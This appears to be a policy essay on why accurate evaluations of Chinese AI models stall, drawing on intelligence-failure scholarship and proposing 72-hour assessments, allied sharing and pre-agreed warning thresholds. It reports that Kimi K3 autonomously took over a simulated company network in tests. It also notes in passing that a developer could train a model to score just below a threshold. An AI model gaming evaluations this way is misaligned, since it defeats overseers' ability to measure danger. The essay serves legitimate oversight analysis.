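Scholars of intelligence agencies have tried to explain why leaders ignore correct warnings, a problem that predates language models. Their work suggests that CAISI could publish faster and still change little unless officials decide beforehand how they would respond to a bad result.

### Why correct warnings go unused

Sherman Kent ran the office that wrote America's National Intelligence Estimates until the end of 1967. In a 1968 essay, which appears in CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, he compared an estimate to a pyramid. The base is made of facts, which analysts usually know better than their readers. The top is a conclusion that analysts reach by reasoning, and any educated reader can reason too. Kent cited interviews with scores of policymakers who were grateful for facts but cool towards estimates.

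Kent expected every estimate to be bad news for at least one important reader, whose first reaction would be disbelief. Readers who already agree with an estimate find it unnecessary, and those who disagree look for weaknesses in its foundations. It is most useful to the layman who has to decide, often the president. Officials may also set aside even a good estimate for domestic reasons, such as a lobby or the budget. Kent therefore told analysts to aim for credibility and let influence follow. The worst thing they could do was look ahead to where their reasoning led, dislike the conclusion, and rework the argument to reach a safer one. If readers caught them doing this two or three times, nobody would believe them again.

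CAISI's scores for Kimi K3 belong to the base of Kent's pyramid, and few people disputed them. Sacks added the conclusion at the top when he claimed that the panic should end.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent in judging it, and the reforms that follow one failure decay before the next. Betts blamed most major failures more on leaders' psychology than on analysts who missed the data, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Leaders also have too little time. Betts, who served briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, couldn't read all the analysis relevant even to that job.

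False alarms make this worse. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. No attack came in May, and when the chief of staff correctly expected one in October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist before a major one. DeepSeek's publications of late 2024 were such signals. Betts still thought modest reform worthwhile. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) reports that he advised small changes because improving one part of an intelligence system damages another.

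Jervis (2006), in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform*, wrote that policymakers always say they want the best intelligence but don't, because good intelligence raises doubts and challenges policy. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the reasons he gave in 2010. Presidents need the agencies' backing to win public support for a policy. They also need to sleep at night, which is easier if the chosen policy seems better than the alternatives in every respect. And doubt at the top can spread through the ranks and ruin a policy before it starts.

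Even good news can be unwelcome if it undermines the case for a policy. The CIA told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but his policy depended on the belief that they would. Similarly, an administration that opposes regulation on the grounds that China is close behind would have little use for a finding that China is far behind.

Dahl is more hopeful. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he finds that governments prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical warning and leaders who are receptive to it. Broad strategic warning, which leaders often say they want, is usually too vague to create urgency. Air University Press notes that Dahl rejects the common view that the Americans had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor and misunderstood it. He thinks they lacked tactical intelligence and reacted poorly to what they had. He advises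 building relations between analysts and decision makers before a crisis.

A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that Dahl overlooks a difference between his cases, since military commanders are more used to acting under uncertainty. CIA's *Strategic Warning* adds that the last days before an attack often bring no clearer warning, and that timing is among the hardest things to judge. AI testers have an easier job, because Moonshot announced in advance when it would release Kimi K3's weights, and a hijacking rate is about as specific as a warning can be. Of Dahl's two conditions, a receptive leader is more often missing.

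### Six explanations and the AI record

| Explanation | What happened with Chinese AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous signals | Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking and still completed an attack alone, so both sides could use the result | Good |
| Conflicting estimates | Published views of the gap ranged from "effectively closed" to eight months, mostly because they measured different things | Weak; no official is known to have delayed a decision over this |
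| Secrecy that narrows the audience | CAISI's first tests of R1 reportedly stayed inside the Commerce Department for months | Good, if the insider account is right |
| Political pressure on findings | The White House removed a CAISI director after four days, and results on propaganda stopped appearing | Possible; nobody has shown that a score changed |
| Weak institutions | CAISI has a small budget, and its results reach the National Security Council only if someone brings them | Good |
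| No agreed action | No public rule ties any result on a Chinese model to any step | Very good |

The last explanation has its own literature. George and Holl (1997) named the problem in the title of *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* finds that even robust systems for predicting wars rarely lead to timely action, partly because governments seldom connect them to preventive measures.

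Findings can stall even when they are accurate and public. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American agencies correctly judged that an invasion was likely and when it would come, published much of what they knew, and sent the CIA's director to Moscow. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response still fell short of the warning.

Proctor (2024) argues that the work of warning is incomplete until someone has persuasively delivered the warning to people with the authority to act. This is in some tension with Kent, who feared that analysts who tried too hard to persuade would seem like one more voice in the policy dispute. A government can satisfy both by having one office measure the models and another deliver the findings. CAISI does the measuring, but nobody appears to have the ongoing job of taking each result to the official who could use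 it.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

Officials who learn that China trails by eight months may be right to do nothing. Banning Chinese models would raise costs for the American companies that use them, and the American lead gives defenders some time to prepare. If export controls are meant to keep China behind, and it is behind, it may be sensible to leave the controls unchanged. CAISI's evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2 led to no known federal decision, which is about as consistent with a sound decision not to act as with a stall.

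The argument for waiting doesn't apply to every finding. If a bank's agent is easy to hijack, an American model's eight-month lead doesn't make the bank safer. The lag is also temporary, so an official who decides to wait needs to set a date to review the finding.

In *Red Lines*, published on 12 June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials should ask what Chinese systems can do, not how they compare with American ones. It says such comparisons breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. CNAS also warns that a system not yet good enough for autonomous hacking in early 2026 could become so by the end of the year. Less than six weeks after the paper was published, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had taken over a simulated company network. However, comparing Chinese and American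 systems is still the right way to judge export controls.

### A legal basis and more money

CAISI's duties have no basis in statute, so a commerce secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025. In July 2026, Transformer described two House proposals that would change this. The larger is the Great American AI Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, several times its current funding. Its sponsors hadn't yet introduced it, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because of a section overriding state AI laws.

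The smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, reached a committee markup in late June. It would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected that $20 million would let CAISI do much the same work slightly better. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

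Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have the majority in the new Congress, which a technology industry coalition has asked to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats had objected to the section on state laws, not to CAISI, so a bill without that section may do better. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

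A statute would address institutional weakness and some of the political pressure, since no secretary could then abolish CAISI by memo, but it wouldn't make anyone use the results. The smaller bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State or Defense departments, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Energy has supercomputers and staff cleared to handle classified information. Moving CAISI to a security department would avoid the conflict with Commerce's mission but would probably make publishing harder, which also causes findings to stall.

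The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre that would send rapid assessments and warnings directly to the president. This would deliver findings in the way Proctor asks for. It would also bring the testers closer to the people with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding, so the centre would need a legal guarantee of independence.

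Other proposals would make testing compulsory before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes CAISI as a possible filter for unacceptably dangerous models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a weaker framework, in which CAISI couldn't block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. It would help with assessing Chinese AI only indirectly. Moonshot won't submit its models to the Commerce Department, but CAISI would have guaranteed access to the American models it compares with Chinese ones.

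### A public assessment within 72 hours

CNAS's best-known recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Commerce would also send a classified version to American agencies, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours of the release. The assessments would cover new model families and upgrades as large as the one from R1 to R1-0528. Commerce would announce beforehand which developers and systems it planned to test, including at least seven leading Chinese developers. Every assessment would include tests for hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship.

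CNAS wants Congress to give CAISI at least $10–20 million a year for this work. It thinks NIST already has the legal authority, so the commerce secretary could make the deadline binding with a directive. A directive is quick and inexpensive, but a secretary can also withdraw or ignore it.

The deadline would mainly remove delay and secrecy. Commerce's leaders could hardly have spent months deciding what to do with the R1 results if everyone had expected to see them on the third day. Announcing the list in advance would also make selective publication harder, because readers would notice a missing report.

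Kimi K3 shows how hard a 72-hour deadline would be to meet. UK AISI and CAISI needed seven days for two tests of hacking. The deadline would have fallen on 19 July, eight days before the weights came out, so CAISI would have had to send its questions through Moonshot's service or another provider's. To protect its private tests, CAISI could publish results from public tests within 72 hours and run the private ones once it has the weights, but the first report would then cover only the tests that developers can most easily prepare for.

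The releases also come in bunches. According to CNAS, Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new systems within a few weeks around the Lunar New Year in 2026. A small staff facing several deadlines at once would test less carefully, and Kent's warning about credibility applies to errors as well as bias. CNAS replies that even a preliminary evaluation is better than leaving companies to adopt a model with no independent assessment. This is more convincing for hijacking and jailbreaking, where a rough rate is useful and testers can correct it later, than for an estimate of China's overall lag, which politicians would quote long after any correction.

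The introduction to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) raises a different objection. It calls the CNAS report a product of confrontational thinking that uses talk of threats to lobby for suppressing Chinese AI. CNAS does say that its proposals should complement efforts to "degrade the Chinese AI ecosystem", but a hijacking rate can be accurate regardless of why it was measured.

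### A standing comparison

CNAS also wants Commerce to report twice a year on China's AI companies and their supply chains. The China AI Power Act, which Representative James Moylan introduced in November 2025, would require one such report a year. CNAS argues that Congress has left nearly all action against Chinese AI to the executive branch since 2017, and that without regular reports lawmakers can't judge whether the policy works.

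A standing comparison of American and Chinese capability would require running the same tests on both countries' models at fixed intervals. This would help most with conflicting estimates and ambiguous signals. CAISI's figures for V4 and GLM-5.2 can't establish a trend because the mix of tests changed between the two evaluations. Testers have to replace tests that have become too easy, but they can run the old and new sets on the same models once and link the two series, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

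The work would take staff away from testing new models, and its results would age quickly. A report with a cut-off at the end of May 2026 would have missed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out before the next edition. A regular headline figure would also encourage treating the competition as a league table, a habit that CNAS criticises. Publishing the figure alongside a list of the dangerous tasks that Chinese models can newly perform would help.

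### Sharing with allies

CNAS proposes that the State Department hold monthly meetings with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, attended by officials senior enough to make decisions. The group would have four months to begin work on a common way of testing Chinese models, a sequence for releasing results and warnings, and a process for acting together. CNAS considers the existing international network of testing institutes unsuitable because some members hedge between Washington and Beijing and the network can't coordinate restrictions.

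Sharing would bring secret findings to more readers, reduce conflict between national estimates, and protect against political pressure in any one country. If the US stopped publishing, the UK or Japan could continue, as Japan's evaluation of GLM-5.3 showed. CNAS complained in June that UK AISI's publications had never mentioned a Chinese model, and within weeks UK AISI had published on three.

CNAS acknowledges that the group could meet regularly and achieve little, and says its members should dissolve it if it has no measurable results within a year. The plan for coordinated release carries another risk, because if ten governments must agree on when to publish, the most reluctant one sets the date. Letting each government publish its own unclassified results after a few days would keep most of the benefit of coordination.

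### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold is a test result at which officials have agreed to take a particular step. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes a threshold for AI companies as a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible and a company may decide not to release a model. The American government can't stop a Chinese release, so it would need steps that still help afterwards, such as warning hospitals, barring the model from federal systems or giving defenders early access to a stronger American model.

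Trump's June 2026 order already ties a hacking threshold to early government access to models, but it applies to American developers, who offer that access voluntarily. For Chinese models, CNAS suggests goals such as delaying certain kinds of autonomous hacking until 2028, though it concedes that today's benchmarks don't fully support this approach.

Suppose officials agree that CISA will send hospitals an urgent warning if a downloadable model can take over a simulated company network in 30 per cent of attempts. Because chance will distort a small test, they set the trigger at 20 per cent. The results below assume that the attempts are independent.

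| Test | Chance of a warning if the true rate is 30 per cent | Chance of a warning if the true rate is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, trigger at 2 successes | 85 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 40 attempts, trigger at 8 successes | 94 per cent | 4 per cent |

The longer test cuts false alarms by more than four-fifths. A full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 40 runs would cost less than $2,000, so the main drawback is the time they would take.

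This remedy directly addresses the lack of an agreed action. It also makes Kent's peep ahead much harder, because officials choose the rule before they know which model will meet it or whose policy will look bad as a result. They can still choose a bad test, and a rival can train a model to score just below the threshold. Jervis's work suggests that leaders will resist anything that limits their choices, and an automatic ban would limit them a lot. They are more likely to accept an automatic advisory, which commits them to little and which CISA can withdraw.

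Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, so it wouldn't have set off the warning in this example. If such a rule had existed in July 2026, Congress and the hospitals would have known that the government had considered the danger and chosen to wait, and what result would lead it to issue a warning.
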